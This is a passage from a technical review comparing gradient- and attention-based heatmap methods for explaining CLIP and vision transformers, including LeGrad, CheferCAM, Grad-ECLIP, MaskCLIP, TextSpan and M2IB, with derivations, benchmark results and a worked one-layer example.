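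None of these versions multiplies the attention weights back in, so the table does not isolate the effect of dropping them, which is the main change from CheferCAM. CheferCAM's results give an indirect comparison. On ViT-L/14 it scored 50.37 and 20.14, about the same as LeGrad with the ReLU but without layer scores. On that model, LeGrad's advantage in masking tests therefore seems to come from the layer scores and not from dropping the attention weights. On ViT-H/14, LeGrad without layer scores got 59.55 in the first test, already three points above CheferCAM's 56.56, so other differences between the methods must matter there. It is also unclear from the description of the ablation whether the versions without layer scores still used the attention maps of every layer.

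Another test on ViT-L/14 reduced negative gradients instead of removing them. Multiplying them by 0.1 barely changed the results, at 54.33 and 15.39. A factor of 0.5 gave 53.25 and 15.84, and the scores kept worsening as the factor approached 1, which is the same as using no ReLU. Because the decline was steady, the ReLU's benefit is unlikely to be an accident of one setting.

The reason for discarding negative gradients is less clear. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) traces the practice to Chefer and colleagues and shows examples in which maps that weighted attention by absolute gradients no longer distinguished between classes, while those that kept both positive and negative gradients didn't fully cover the relevant region. These examples explain why researchers prefer positive gradients, but the ReLU still removes information, because it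 assigns zero both to a patch where more attention would lower the score and to a patch with no effect.

### Layers, model size and training data

The best number of layers depends on the model. In the masking tests, ViT-B/16 did best when LeGrad used only a few of the last layers, while ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved as more layers were included. On OpenImagesV7, which tests localisation from a text prompt, adding layers helped all the models up to a point, and the larger ones needed more. Bousselham and colleagues recommend the last 40 per cent as a compromise, which means about 5 of 12 layers in ViT-B/16 and 10 of 24 in ViT-L/14.

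The LeGrad paper also describes the method as free of hyperparameters. This is true if users always include every layer, but the experiments show that including every layer is not always best.

The maps for individual layers fit these results. For the prompt "a photo of a cat", most of the heat in ViT-B/16 came from the last two layers. In ViT-H/14, earlier layers also contributed, and the heat from layers 8 and 9 was concentrated on the cats' heads. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that larger models gather information over more layers.

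Which layer has the strongest gradients also depends on the training data, even when the architecture is the same. Bousselham and colleagues measured the size of LeGrad's gradients at each layer on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, for CLIP encoders trained on different image-text collections. The strongest layer differed between OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ViT-L/14 from MetaCLIP, a Meta project that rebuilt CLIP's training data. A layer chosen by trial on one encoder, such as layer 8, which they used for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, may therefore be a poor choice for another encoder with the same architecture. LeGrad averages over layers, so it doesn't require choosing one.

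For most classes and models, the strongest layers were near the end of the network. The class "person" was an exception, with more signal in the middle layers across all model sizes and training sets. Bousselham and colleagues suggest that the network recognises people early because they appear so often in the training data. They did not test this idea. If it is correct, other common classes should show the same pattern.

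The attention gradient for a patch grows with the length of the patch's value vector, so a layer with longer value vectors can dominate the average even if those vectors carry no more information about the object. Since value vectors are activations, LeGrad only partly avoids the problem that differing activation ranges cause for Grad-CAM.

### Speed

Using many layers should not make LeGrad slow, because each layer's gradient passes back through only that layer's MLP block and attention output. Together, these short backward passes take about as much compute as one long pass through the same layers.

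Bousselham and colleagues write in their supplement that a single backward pass is enough. But each layer's score also depends on the attention maps of all earlier layers, so if a program simply differentiates the sum of the layer scores, the gradients for earlier layers will include contributions from later layers' scores. To avoid this, the program has to run a separate short pass for each layer or block the gradient between layers.

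CheferCAM's matrix products should not take long either. Multiplying 197 by 197 matrices across 12 layers takes fewer than 0.1 billion multiplications, while one forward pass takes roughly 17 billion, since most of the network's 86 million parameters act on each of 197 tokens.

### Sensitivity or contribution

The theoretical argument for LeGrad starts from a first-order Taylor expansion, which predicts how the score changes when the attention weights change by a small amount $\Delta A$:

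$$s(A+\Delta A) \approx s(A) + \sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{ij}}\,\Delta A_{ij}.$$

Bousselham and colleagues take this expansion as support for using the gradient as a proxy for influence, but it supports CheferCAM equally well. Removing an attention weight means setting $\Delta A_{ij} = -A_{ij}$, and the predicted fall in the score is CheferCAM's product of gradient and attention. LeGrad's value is the predicted effect of increasing each weight by the same small amount. LeGrad can therefore highlight a patch the model ignored, because attention to it would have raised the score. This helps find patches that match the prompt, but it does not show what the model relied on.

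As with CheferCAM, each gradient is a product $g_i\cdot v_j$, where $g_i$ is the score's derivative at the head's output and $v_j$ is the patch's value vector. The attention weights don't appear in this product and affect it only through the point at which the MLP block and the normalisation are differentiated. If both were linear, $g_i$ would be the same for every row and would not depend on attention. Each head would then compare the patches' value vectors with one fixed direction, as in a similarity map, and the layer's heatmap would stay the same even if the head attended to different patches. The real network isn't linear, so LeGrad only tends towards this behaviour.

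Some background tokens attract much attention. Bousselham and colleagues argue that LeGrad filters them out because their gradients are close to zero. The formula allows this but doesn't guarantee it. A token's gradient is small only if its value vector has little effect in the direction of the prompt, and a token can draw heavy attention without meeting that condition.

LeGrad also treats each attention weight as if it could change alone, although the weights in a row always add up to one. Because of this constraint, adding the same amount to every gradient in a row doesn't change the estimated effect of any possible shift in attention, but it can change LeGrad's map. Suppose two patches have gradients of 0.03 and 0.01. Adding 0.05 to both gives 0.08 and 0.06, and the final rescaling removes the added amount. Subtracting 0.05 gives −0.02 and −0.04, so the ReLU sets both to zero and the row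 adds nothing to the map, although the first patch is still the better one to attend to. Subtracting the attention-weighted average of the gradients, as WISH does, would prevent this.

### Early layers and the final text vector

CLIP's training aligned the text vector with the output of the last layer, but LeGrad compares the text vector with the output of every layer. In a 12-layer encoder, the tokens after layer 3 still have nine layers to go through, and training didn't require them to match a text at that point.

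Skip connections partly justify this, because they can carry a feature from an early layer to the end with its direction unchanged. But later layers can also change or cancel the feature, and LeGrad doesn't account for this because each gradient stops at its own layer. Bousselham and colleagues see stopping there as an advantage, because it isolates a layer's contribution before later processing obscures it. However, it also means that the heatmap can highlight a patch because of a feature that the network later discards.

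In the ablation, intermediate scores improved both masking results on both models, so they carry useful information. The results levelled off with additional layers, which suggests that the earliest scores add little. Neither result shows that an early layer's score measures progress towards the model's final decision, which the supplement's term "proto-decision" implies.

The supplement also interprets the average over layers as an approximate integral of sensitivity along the network's computation. Integrating the gradient of a single function would recover changes in that function, but LeGrad differentiates a different score at each layer. The supplement also suggests that adding up the layers implicitly accounts for the conservation rule in relevance propagation. But LeGrad discards negative gradients and rescales every map to the same range, so its heat doesn't add up to the score.

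The supplement's strongest claim is that, under "mild regularity conditions", the gradient is provably an unbiased estimator of local sensitivity near the given attention map. It gives no derivation and does not specify the random variation over which the estimate would be unbiased. The claim is true by definition at the attention map itself, where local sensitivity is the gradient, but it is false in general over a surrounding region. For example, if $s = a^3$, the gradient at $a = 0$ is 0, but its average between −1 and 1 is 1. Attention weights also cannot fall below zero, so most weights in a sparse map can only increase.

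### A test on artificial birds

Bousselham and colleagues also tested LeGrad on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time. They used a ViT-B/16 classifier trained on these images. All scores have a maximum of 1, and higher is better.

| Method | Single deletion | Preservation | Deletion | Target sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
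| Rollout | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Chefer LRP | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| LeGrad | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The single-deletion test comes closest to measuring contribution, because it compares the heat on each part with the drop in the score when that part is removed. LeGrad scored highest, but only 0.01 above rollout, which does not depend on the class, so the test hardly separates these methods. LeGrad did worse than the relevance method in the preservation test, which keeps only the parts marked as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same, but it was slightly better at distinguishing classes. On this classifier, measuring sensitivity did not noticeably harm the ranking of parts. However, the classifier was trained on artificial birds, and its attention may be less sparse than CLIP's. Sensitivity and contribution differ most when attention is sparse.

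### Changing the prompt vector, the layers or the heads

*MaskInversion* uses LeGrad in reverse. Given a mask around part of an image, it takes a copy of CLIP's class token and adjusts that vector until its LeGrad map matches the mask, while the network stays fixed. Bousselham and colleagues then use the adjusted vector to classify or describe the marked region, and report better results than other methods on several such tasks. This suggests that LeGrad's maps contain information about what is in a region, because a vector adjusted only to make its map match the mask also captures the region's content.

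To save time, *MaskInversion* uses only the last layer. It also uses the equation $\partial s/\partial A = (\partial \bar z/\partial A)\cdot w$, in which the prompt affects the gradient only through $w$. The first factor can therefore be computed once per image and multiplied by any new $w$ to get the gradient, without another backward pass. This takes more memory, because a vector has to be stored for every attention weight in the layer.

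The equation also shows a weakness that LeGrad shares with the other gradient methods. If the text vectors for two related words share a component, that component adds the same gradients to both words' maps. Bilgiç (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, attributes heat in the wrong places to this shared meaning and lists LeGrad among the methods that use the text vector unmodified. The proposed fix changes the vector before the heatmap method runs, so LeGrad's own steps can stay the same.

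LeGrad gives all layers and heads equal weight, but some other methods do not. *FocusViT* weights each head individually and combines layers according to how faithful their maps are in a validation step. It also goes back to multiplying attention by gradients. For models that generate text, DEX-AR and WISH use positive gradients without attention weights, as LeGrad does, but favour certain heads. WISH did much better with a few selected heads, so LeGrad's equal average over heads may not suit large language models.

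## Grad-ECLIP and other methods built for CLIP

CheferCAM and LeGrad work on vision transformers in general, while four other methods are built around how CLIP scores an image against a text. Grad-ECLIP splits CLIP's last attention step into one contribution per patch. MaskCLIP and TextSpan compare parts of the image encoder's computation directly with the text vector. M2IB adds noise inside the network to find the features that the match depends on.

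### Splitting the score into patches

Zhao and colleagues derive Grad-ECLIP from the last layer of the image encoder, where the class token's attention output is a weighted sum of value vectors:

$$o = \sum_j A_{0j}\,v_j.$$

They replace everything after this step with a linear function of $o$, chosen so that its gradient equals that of the real score. Its weights are therefore $g = \partial s/\partial o$, with one entry per channel, and the score splits into one term per token:

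$$s \approx g\cdot o = \sum_j A_{0j}\,(g\cdot v_j).$$

Each term is a patch's attention weight times the dot product of the gradient $g$ and the patch's value vector $v_j$. Suppose $g$ is (0.2, −0.1). A patch with the value vector (3, 1) then has $g\cdot v_j = 0.5$, and with an attention weight of 0.4 it contributes 0.2. A patch with the value vector (1, 4) has $g\cdot v_j = -0.2$ and lowers the score. Grad-ECLIP sets such negative terms to zero.

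The approximation covers only what the last attention step adds to the class token. The skip connection also carries the token's earlier content. The derivation handles this by repeating the same split in earlier layers, but it has no separate term for the MLP blocks. The cosine adds a complication because it divides by the length of the image vector. If the gradient passes through that division, the contributions of all parts of a fully linear network add up to zero instead of to the score, because lengthening the image vector doesn't change the cosine. The sign of a term then shows whether a patch turns the image vector towards the text (positive) or away from it (negative).

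Cui and Fan point out in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) that $g\cdot v_j$ is the attention gradient. Up to this point, the formula is therefore CheferCAM restricted to the last layer and a single head. The main difference is that Grad-ECLIP then replaces the attention weight.

### Query-key similarities instead of softmax attention

With the softmax weights left in the formula, Zhao and colleagues found that the maps looked the same as raw attention. CLIP's sparse attention gave a few tokens nearly all the heat, although other locations may also hold useful information. They therefore skip the softmax and rescale the products of query and key to run from 0 to 1:

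$$\lambda_j = \frac{q_0\cdot k_j - \min_i q_0\cdot k_i}{\max_i q_0\cdot k_i - \min_i q_0\cdot k_i}, \qquad M_j = \big(\lambda_j\,(g\cdot v_j)\big)^{+}.$$

If four patches have scaled query-key products of 8, 6, 2 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 and 0.0003, while Grad-ECLIP's rescaling gives them 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third patch had almost no influence on the class token, but in Grad-ECLIP it gets a quarter of the first patch's weight. Removing the spatial weight left more noise around objects and in the background, and slightly lowered the scores in masking tests.

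Some of the sparsity probably arises because Grad-ECLIP runs the last attention layer with one head instead of 12. The single head sums the query-key products over all 768 channels and divides by $\sqrt{768}$ instead of $\sqrt{64}$. If all 12 heads agree, the score differences between patches grow by $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5 times, before the softmax exponentiates them. A patch that every head weights 7 times as heavily as another then gets about 850 times the weight.

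Rescaling as in the formula keeps the patches in the same order as the softmax. But according to Cui and Fan, the algorithm first scales the query and keys to length one, which can reverse the order. In their example, the query is (1, 0) and the keys are (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414). Without scaling to length one, the products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the softmax gives the second patch more weight. With it, the products are 0.8 and 0.707, and rescaling gives the first patch 1 and the second 0.

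### How far the map still explains CLIP

Zhao and colleagues merged the original 12 heads into one because maps made with all 12 also highlighted the object's surroundings. Maps for individual heads highlighted different regions, and the researchers infer that separate heads help the model encode context. If so, merging the heads makes the object clearer in the map by hiding context that CLIP may have used.

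Cui and Fan object that the single-head network is a different and worse model. They compared scaled similarities for two image-text pairs. For one of the images, the original CLIP scored the right text at 35.06 and the wrong text at 16.26. The single-head version scored the right text at 17.50 and the wrong text at 22.53, so it ranked the wrong text higher. Two pairs are too few to show how often this happens, but the change in the scores is large. Cui and Fan have a stake in the dispute because reviewers had repeatedly asked them to compare their own methods with Grad-ECLIP.

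They also argue that a heatmap should look only as good as the model performs. In a further experiment, they kept the single head and adjusted its attention map step by step to raise the score. As the score rose, the product of attention and gradient became more concentrated on the object, while Grad-ECLIP's $\lambda$ stayed the same because it does not depend on the attention map. This shows that Grad-ECLIP is insensitive to changes in attention. The general principle is less convincing, because a map can correctly identify the patches behind a low score.

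Using a single head degrades the image maps less than the similarity scores suggest. Grad-ECLIP uses only the last layer of the image encoder, and the 11 earlier layers run as usual, so the last layer's queries, keys and values are the same as in the original CLIP. The altered attention output affects the map only through $g$, which changes because the slopes of the MLP block and the normalisations depend on their input. If everything after attention were linear, as the derivation assumes, $g$ would not change.

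Grad-ECLIP's single head discards information about which head attended where. With 12 heads, each head's share of $g\cdot v_j$ would have its own weight, but Grad-ECLIP multiplies the whole sum by one $\lambda_j$, so its map cannot serve as a breakdown of CLIP's actual score. The map may still predict which regions CLIP depends on. Zhao and colleagues' masking tests, in which Grad-ECLIP did well, are better evidence for that than the derivation.

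Grad-ECLIP also works on CLIP's convolutional version, which ends in an attention pooling layer, and on ordinary vision transformer classifiers. It does not apply directly to models such as ALBEF, which mix image and text in extra attention layers after the encoders. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, Grad-ECLIP took 0.017 seconds to produce a heatmap and CheferCAM took 0.023 seconds.

### Why one layer works best for images

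In principle, Grad-ECLIP can compute a map for every layer and add the maps up. Zhao and colleagues tested this on COCO, a dataset of photographs with captions. They restored the hottest pixels to a blank image (insertion), removed them from the full image (deletion), and measured how often CLIP matched images and captions correctly. The score is the average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion, so higher is better. They ran a similar test on the captions, removing or restoring one word at a time. The table gives the results for text retrieval, in which CLIP finds the right caption for an image.

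| Layers added up, starting from the last | Image heatmap | Word heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0505 | 0.0108 |
| 2 | 0.0253 | 0.0525 |
| 4 | −0.0652 | 0.0643 |
| 8 | −0.2439 | 0.0766 |
| 12 | −0.1869 | 0.0277 |

For images, the last layer alone did best, and adding eight layers made the map much worse. Zhao and colleagues explain that lower layers contain less semantic information and add noise. A score below zero is not unusual in this test because it covers only half the pixels. Deletion leaves at least half the image and insertion restores at most half, so even a random ranking should score higher in deletion than in insertion.

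LeGrad's gains from using more layers are compatible with this result. In the masking tests by Bousselham and colleagues, these gains appeared only on encoders larger than ViT-B/16, the model that Zhao and colleagues used.

The two methods also measure different things in early layers. Grad-ECLIP differentiates CLIP's final score, while LeGrad uses a separate score for each layer, so Grad-ECLIP's linear approximation of an early layer has to hold across all the later ones. Grad-ECLIP also follows only what the class token takes directly from the patches, whereas LeGrad averages over every token's attention. In early layers, patches may exchange much of the useful information with each other. The poor result for eight layers therefore shows that Grad-ECLIP's sum does not extend well to early layers, but it does not show that those layers are irrelevant.

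### Heatmaps for words

Grad-ECLIP explains the text encoder in the same way. The end-of-text token replaces the class token, $g$ becomes the gradient of the score with respect to that token's attention output, and each word gets a value of $\lambda_j\,(g\cdot v_j)$, with negatives set to zero. The word scores are computed for one fixed image, so the same caption can have different scores for different images. For a photograph with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", "dog" and "frisbee" scored highest, which matched the hot regions in the image.

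Grad-ECLIP works best with more layers for words than for images, though adding layers helps only up to a point. For words, Zhao and colleagues use the last eight layers, which scored highest in the ablation. CheferCAM scored 0.022 in the same test, twice Grad-ECLIP's score with one layer but less than a third of its score with eight. Grad-ECLIP's lead on words therefore depends on the number of layers, which the researchers chose using the same captions. Cui and Fan note that the method switches all eight text layers to a single head. Changes in one layer then alter the queries, keys and values of the next, so the word scores come from a more heavily modified network than the image maps do.

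Zhao and colleagues used these scores to study which words CLIP relies on. They averaged the importance of each of the 1,000 most frequent words in the COCO captions and compared it with human ratings of how concrete the word is. More concrete words tended to be more important ($R^2 = 0.32$). They found no obvious relationship between importance and word frequency, but they measured frequency in a different collection of web text because CLIP's training data is not public.

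### MaskCLIP and the objection to forward-only maps

MaskCLIP needs no gradient. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, designed it to segment images, not to explain predictions. They observed that the linear map after attention can move inside the weighted sum. With $P$ for the linear steps that lead from a value vector to the shared space,

$$P\Big(\sum_j A_{0j}v_j\Big) = \sum_j A_{0j}\,Pv_j.$$

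Each $Pv_j$ can therefore be compared directly with CLIP's text vectors. MaskCLIP discards the queries and keys and uses the similarity between $Pv_j$ and the text vector as the heat of patch $j$. Zhou and colleagues avoid the last layer's ordinary patch outputs because CLIP's training covered only the query that produces the image vector, not the queries of individual patches. Segmentation based on those patch outputs failed.

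Two optional steps refine the segmentation. Key smoothing averages the predictions of patches with similar keys, and prompt denoising removes any class whose confidence stays below 0.5 throughout the image. According to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), the value-only path has become a widely used reference in research on CLIP segmentation.

Grad-ECLIP resembles MaskCLIP, although it uses gradients and MaskCLIP uses similarities. If everything after attention were linear and the length of the image vector were fixed, $g\cdot v_j$ would be proportional to $w\cdot Pv_j$. If $\lambda_j$ were also dropped, the only difference between the methods would be that MaskCLIP divides by the length of each patch's vector.

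Zhao and colleagues object that similarity maps use only the forward pass, so the features they highlight may not have contributed to the prediction. They make the same criticism of CLIP Surgery, another similarity method, which also changes the encoder's structure. The objection is correct for MaskCLIP, because without queries and keys its map cannot distinguish a patch with an attention weight of 0.5 from one with a weight of 0.0001. It also partly applies to Grad-ECLIP, because $\lambda_j$ can give substantial weight to a patch whose softmax attention weight is close to zero.

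### TextSpan's sum over heads and patches

A forward-only method can avoid this problem if it keeps the attention weights. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the skip connections to write the image vector as a sum:

$$F_I = Pz_0^0 + \sum_l P a^l + \sum_l P m^l.$$

Here $z_0^0$ is the class token at the start, $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention step and the MLP block of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the projection into the shared space. Each attention term splits further by head and by token. With $W^{l,h}$ for a head's combined value and output matrices, the total contribution of patch $j$ and its heat are

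$$c_j = \sum_{l,h} A^{l,h}_{0j}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_j^{l-1}, \qquad M_j = w\cdot c_j.$$

This sum would not hold through the final layer normalisation, so the method treats the mean and spread from the forward pass as constants. The heatmap uses CLIP's real attention weights and all its heads. A patch that the class token never attended to gets no heat, and every positive value reflects a contribution to the image vector that CLIP compared with the text. Dividing by the length of the image vector scales all the contributions equally, so it does not change their order.

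The patch terms do not add up to the whole vector, although the paper writes the two as equal, because they leave out the MLP blocks and the starting class token. To test whether the MLP terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their averages over ImageNet. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent on ViT-B/16 and from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent on ViT-L/14. The omitted terms therefore carry little information that distinguishes one image from another. When the researchers did the same to the attention layers, only the last four had a large effect on accuracy.

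These tests measure direct effects, meaning what a layer adds to the final class token. Early layers and MLP blocks also change the tokens that later attention steps read, and the sum attributes their effect to the position of the token being read. If a background token has absorbed information about a dog, TextSpan places the heat on the background. The sum resolves the objection about unused features but does not show where in the image the features came from.

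For segmentation, the researchers also subtract the average heatmap over all ImageNet classes. The resulting heatmap is $(w-\bar w)\cdot c_j$, where $\bar w$ is the average text vector, so it explains why the image matches one prompt better than the average prompt. Bousselham and colleagues measured 3.8 images per second for TextSpan and 96 for LeGrad on ViT-B/16.

TextSpan is the name of an algorithm that labels the heads, though later papers also use the name for the heatmap. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, the algorithm first picks the one whose text vector accounts for the most variation in a head's output across images. It then removes that vector's direction from the output and repeats the search. Some heads specialised in shapes, colours, counting or places. When each head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 was represented by 60 descriptions and everything else was replaced with averages,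 accuracy was still 72.8 per cent.

An experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, gives causal evidence for these labels. CLIP often classifies these birds by their background. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of the location heads in ViT-L/14 with their averages, and accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent. When they did the same with random heads, the best of five trials reached 57.7 per cent. On the larger ViT-H/14, replacing the location heads' outputs raised accuracy only from 37.2 to 43.3 per cent. The experiment supports the split by head more directly than the split by patch, which it did not test.

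### M2IB, which adds noise to the features

M2IB tests what the match needs by disturbing the network. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, take the features $x$ at one layer and mix them with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z = m\odot x + \sigma\,(1-m)\odot\varepsilon.$$

The mask $m$ has one entry for every number in $x$. An entry of 1 leaves the feature intact, and an entry of 0 replaces it with noise of size $\sigma$. For each image-text pair, the method searches for the mask that maximises

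$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(F_I(z),\,F_T)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

The first term rewards a good match between the noisy image and the text. The second penalises information that gets through, measured as the distance between the distribution of $z$ and pure noise. Features stay intact if they help the match enough to outweigh the penalty, and the heatmap shows where they are. A separate mask in the text encoder scores the words, with the image vector held fixed. The search takes 100 forward passes, or about 1.2 seconds, for each image-text pair.

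Unlike a gradient, this procedure tests large changes and runs the real layers after the noise. But the penalty discourages keeping redundant features. In some examples, M2IB highlighted only part of a bridge or of the sea. Wang and colleagues suggest that CLIP relies on only a few patterns in these cases, although the penalty could also hide parts that CLIP used but did not need. Lowering $\beta$ enlarges the highlighted area, and the map also changes with the noise level and the choice of layer. The maps passed a basic check, because they changed when the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones.

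Wang and colleagues compared methods by covering the hottest quarter of each image with a uniform colour, fine-tuning CLIP on the covered images and measuring its loss on intact ones. A larger increase in loss means that the heatmap marked more useful regions. On web photographs, the loss rose by 10.6 per cent for M2IB and 7.7 per cent for CheferCAM. On chest X-rays, it rose by 38.7 and 24.4 per cent, but the two methods' overlap with radiologists' boxes was almost the same, at 22.6 and 21.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues also recommend using the increase in loss to choose M2IB's settings, which may favour M2IB in that comparison. In Zhao and colleagues' masking tests on ImageNet, CheferCAM did better than M2IB.

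## Five methods worked through on one attention layer

CheferCAM, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP all use the attention gradient and differ mainly in what they multiply it by. In a layer small enough to calculate by hand, we can see how much that factor changes the heatmap. We can also compare each heatmap with the exact contribution of every patch, which is harder to compute for a full network.

The example has one attention head and four patches. The class token gives the patches the attention weights $a = (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01)$ and keeps nothing for itself. Its output $o$ is the weighted sum of the patches' value vectors, and the score is the dot product of $o$ with a vector $w$, which stands for the class or prompt:

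$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad s = w\cdot o = \sum_j a_j\,g_j, \qquad g_j = w\cdot v_j.$$

The number $g_j$ measures how far patch $j$'s value vector points towards the prompt. Let $g = (0.1, 1.0, -0.5, 1.2)$, so patch 4 matches best and patch 3 points away from the prompt. The score is then

$$s = 0.07 + 0.20 - 0.045 + 0.012 = 0.237.$$

### From the attention gradient to five heatmaps

The attention gradient follows from the chain rule. Raising $a_j$ moves the output in the direction of $v_j$, and the score changes with the output at the rate $w$:

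$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o}\cdot\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = w\cdot v_j = g_j.$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives the same product for a transformer's training loss, with the loss's gradient at the head's output in place of $w$. In this example $w$ is fixed, so the attention gradient doesn't depend on the attention weights.

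Raw attention is $a$. AttentionCAM averages the gradient over the patches, which gives 0.45, and multiplies every attention weight by that number. CheferCAM multiplies each weight by its own gradient and sets negative products to zero. LeGrad keeps only the positive gradients. The table shows LeGrad's values before the final rescaling.

Grad-ECLIP needs the products of query and keys, which the attention weights reveal up to a constant. The softmax exponentiates these products, so taking the logarithm recovers them, and rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 removes the constant:

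$$\lambda_j = \frac{\ln a_j - \ln a_{\min}}{\ln a_{\max} - \ln a_{\min}} = (1,\ 0.705,\ 0.517,\ 0).$$

This calculation leaves out the step that first scales the query and keys to length one.

| | Formula | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | $a_jg_j$ | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.045 | 0.012 |
| Raw attention | $a_j$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| AttentionCAM | $0.45\,a_j$ | 0.315 | 0.09 | 0.0405 | 0.0045 |
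| CheferCAM | $(a_jg_j)^+$ | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.012 |
| LeGrad | $(g_j)^+$ | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Grad-ECLIP | $(\lambda_jg_j)^+$ | 0.1 | 0.705 | 0 | 0 |

Raw attention gives patch 1 by far the highest weight, although patch 2 contributes almost three times as much to the score. AttentionCAM ranks the patches the same way, because with one head it multiplies every weight by the same average gradient, which is positive here. A negative average gradient would reverse the ranking.

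CheferCAM differs from AttentionCAM only in that it skips the average and removes negative values patch by patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes how HiResCAM made the same change to the original Grad-CAM by multiplying activations and gradients element by element.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) suggests a measure between raw attention and CheferCAM. It multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, which corrects for patches with small vectors but ignores the vectors' direction. If $w$ has length one and all the value vectors lie along it, the result here is (0.07, 0.20, 0.045, 0.012). Patch 3 then looks helpful although it lowers the score, and the map is the same for every prompt.

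### Sensitivity and contribution

LeGrad ranks patch 4 first, but the patch adds only 0.012 to a score of 0.237 because the class token hardly attends to it. LeGrad's value means that each extra 0.01 of attention on patch 4 would raise the score by 0.012, if the other weights stayed the same. CheferCAM's value is the amount the patch adds.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction with two investments. One returns 1.05 times the money put in and the other returns 10 times. An investor who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 105,000 and 10,000. The gradient is larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. The gradient multiplied by the amount invested is larger for the first, which produced most of the final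 capital. Ancona and colleagues think people usually want an explanation to show where the capital came from.

They also write that the two kinds of attribution converge when the model is linear. But their investment model is linear, and the two kinds rank its inputs in opposite orders, as they do patches 1 and 4 here. The rankings are certain to agree only in special cases, such as when all the inputs are equal and positive.

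The difference may matter less in practice than it does in this example. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, studied text classifiers that end in one attention layer and a linear readout, much like the layer above. They ranked the inputs to that layer by attention weight, gradient, and the product of the two. They removed inputs from the top of each ranking, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, and counted how many removals it took to change the classifier's decision. The gradient and the product often needed fewer removals than attention, and the product was usually only slightly better than the gradient alone.

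Their result supports using the gradient but only weakly supports multiplying it by the attention weight. However, it comes from text classifiers, whose attention is much less concentrated than CLIP's. In the example, removing patch 4, which LeGrad ranks highest, lowers the score only from 0.237 to 0.227, while removing patch 2, which CheferCAM ranks highest, lowers it to 0.046.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing this on CLIP when they removed the factor $\lambda_j$ from Grad-ECLIP. Without it, the formula matches LeGrad's for a single head and layer, except that LeGrad also averages over all tokens. Including $\lambda_j$ raised their combined insertion and deletion score on ImageNet from 0.118 to 0.137 and the share of heat inside the object from 44 to 60 per cent. A spatial weight therefore helps on CLIP, even when it differs from the weight the model used.

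### When attention becomes sparser

Suppose the layer doubles all its query-key products. The order of the patches stays the same, but the softmax exaggerates the differences, and the attention weights become (0.910, 0.074, 0.015, 0.0002). The contributions of patches 1 and 2 are now 0.091 and 0.074, and the score falls to 0.158.

CheferCAM now ranks patch 1 first because its map follows the contributions. If attention were even sharper, nearly all the heat would go to patch 1 and the map would look like raw attention. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used softmax weights in Grad-ECLIP. Patch 2 fades from the map even though its value vector still matches the prompt ten times as well as patch 1's.

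The LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP maps don't change, because LeGrad doesn't use the attention weights in this example and rescaling cancels the doubling in Grad-ECLIP. Both maps keep patch 2 visible, which helps a reader looking for the object, but they don't show that the model now takes more of its score from patch 1 than from patch 2.

### The patch that lowers the score

Patch 3 lowers the score by 0.045, nearly four times the amount that patch 4 adds. CheferCAM, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP all give patch 3 a value of zero, as if it had no effect. Raw attention and AttentionCAM are no better, since they show it as mildly important.

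Ancona and colleagues found that such negative evidence is real in small networks that classify handwritten digits, where covering pixels with negative attributions raised the target class's score. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a feature helped or hurt the score. They worked with input pixels, not attention weights, but the result suggests that many negative values in a large network may be noise, which would be one reason to discard them.

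### Attention weights must add up to one

All of these gradients measure the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, but the weights must add up to one. Accounting for this constraint changes the sign of patch 1's effect. LeGrad gives patch 1 a positive value of 0.1, which is below the attention-weighted average of $g$, 0.237, which is also the score. More attention to patch 1 means less for the other patches, which have a higher $g$ on average. If patch 1's weight rises from 0.70 to 0.71 and the other weights shrink in proportion, the score falls by about 0.005.

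A gradient with respect to the values before the softmax takes this into account. Write $e_j$ for the scaled query-key product of patch $j$. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial a_k/\partial e_j = a_k(\delta_{jk} - a_j)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

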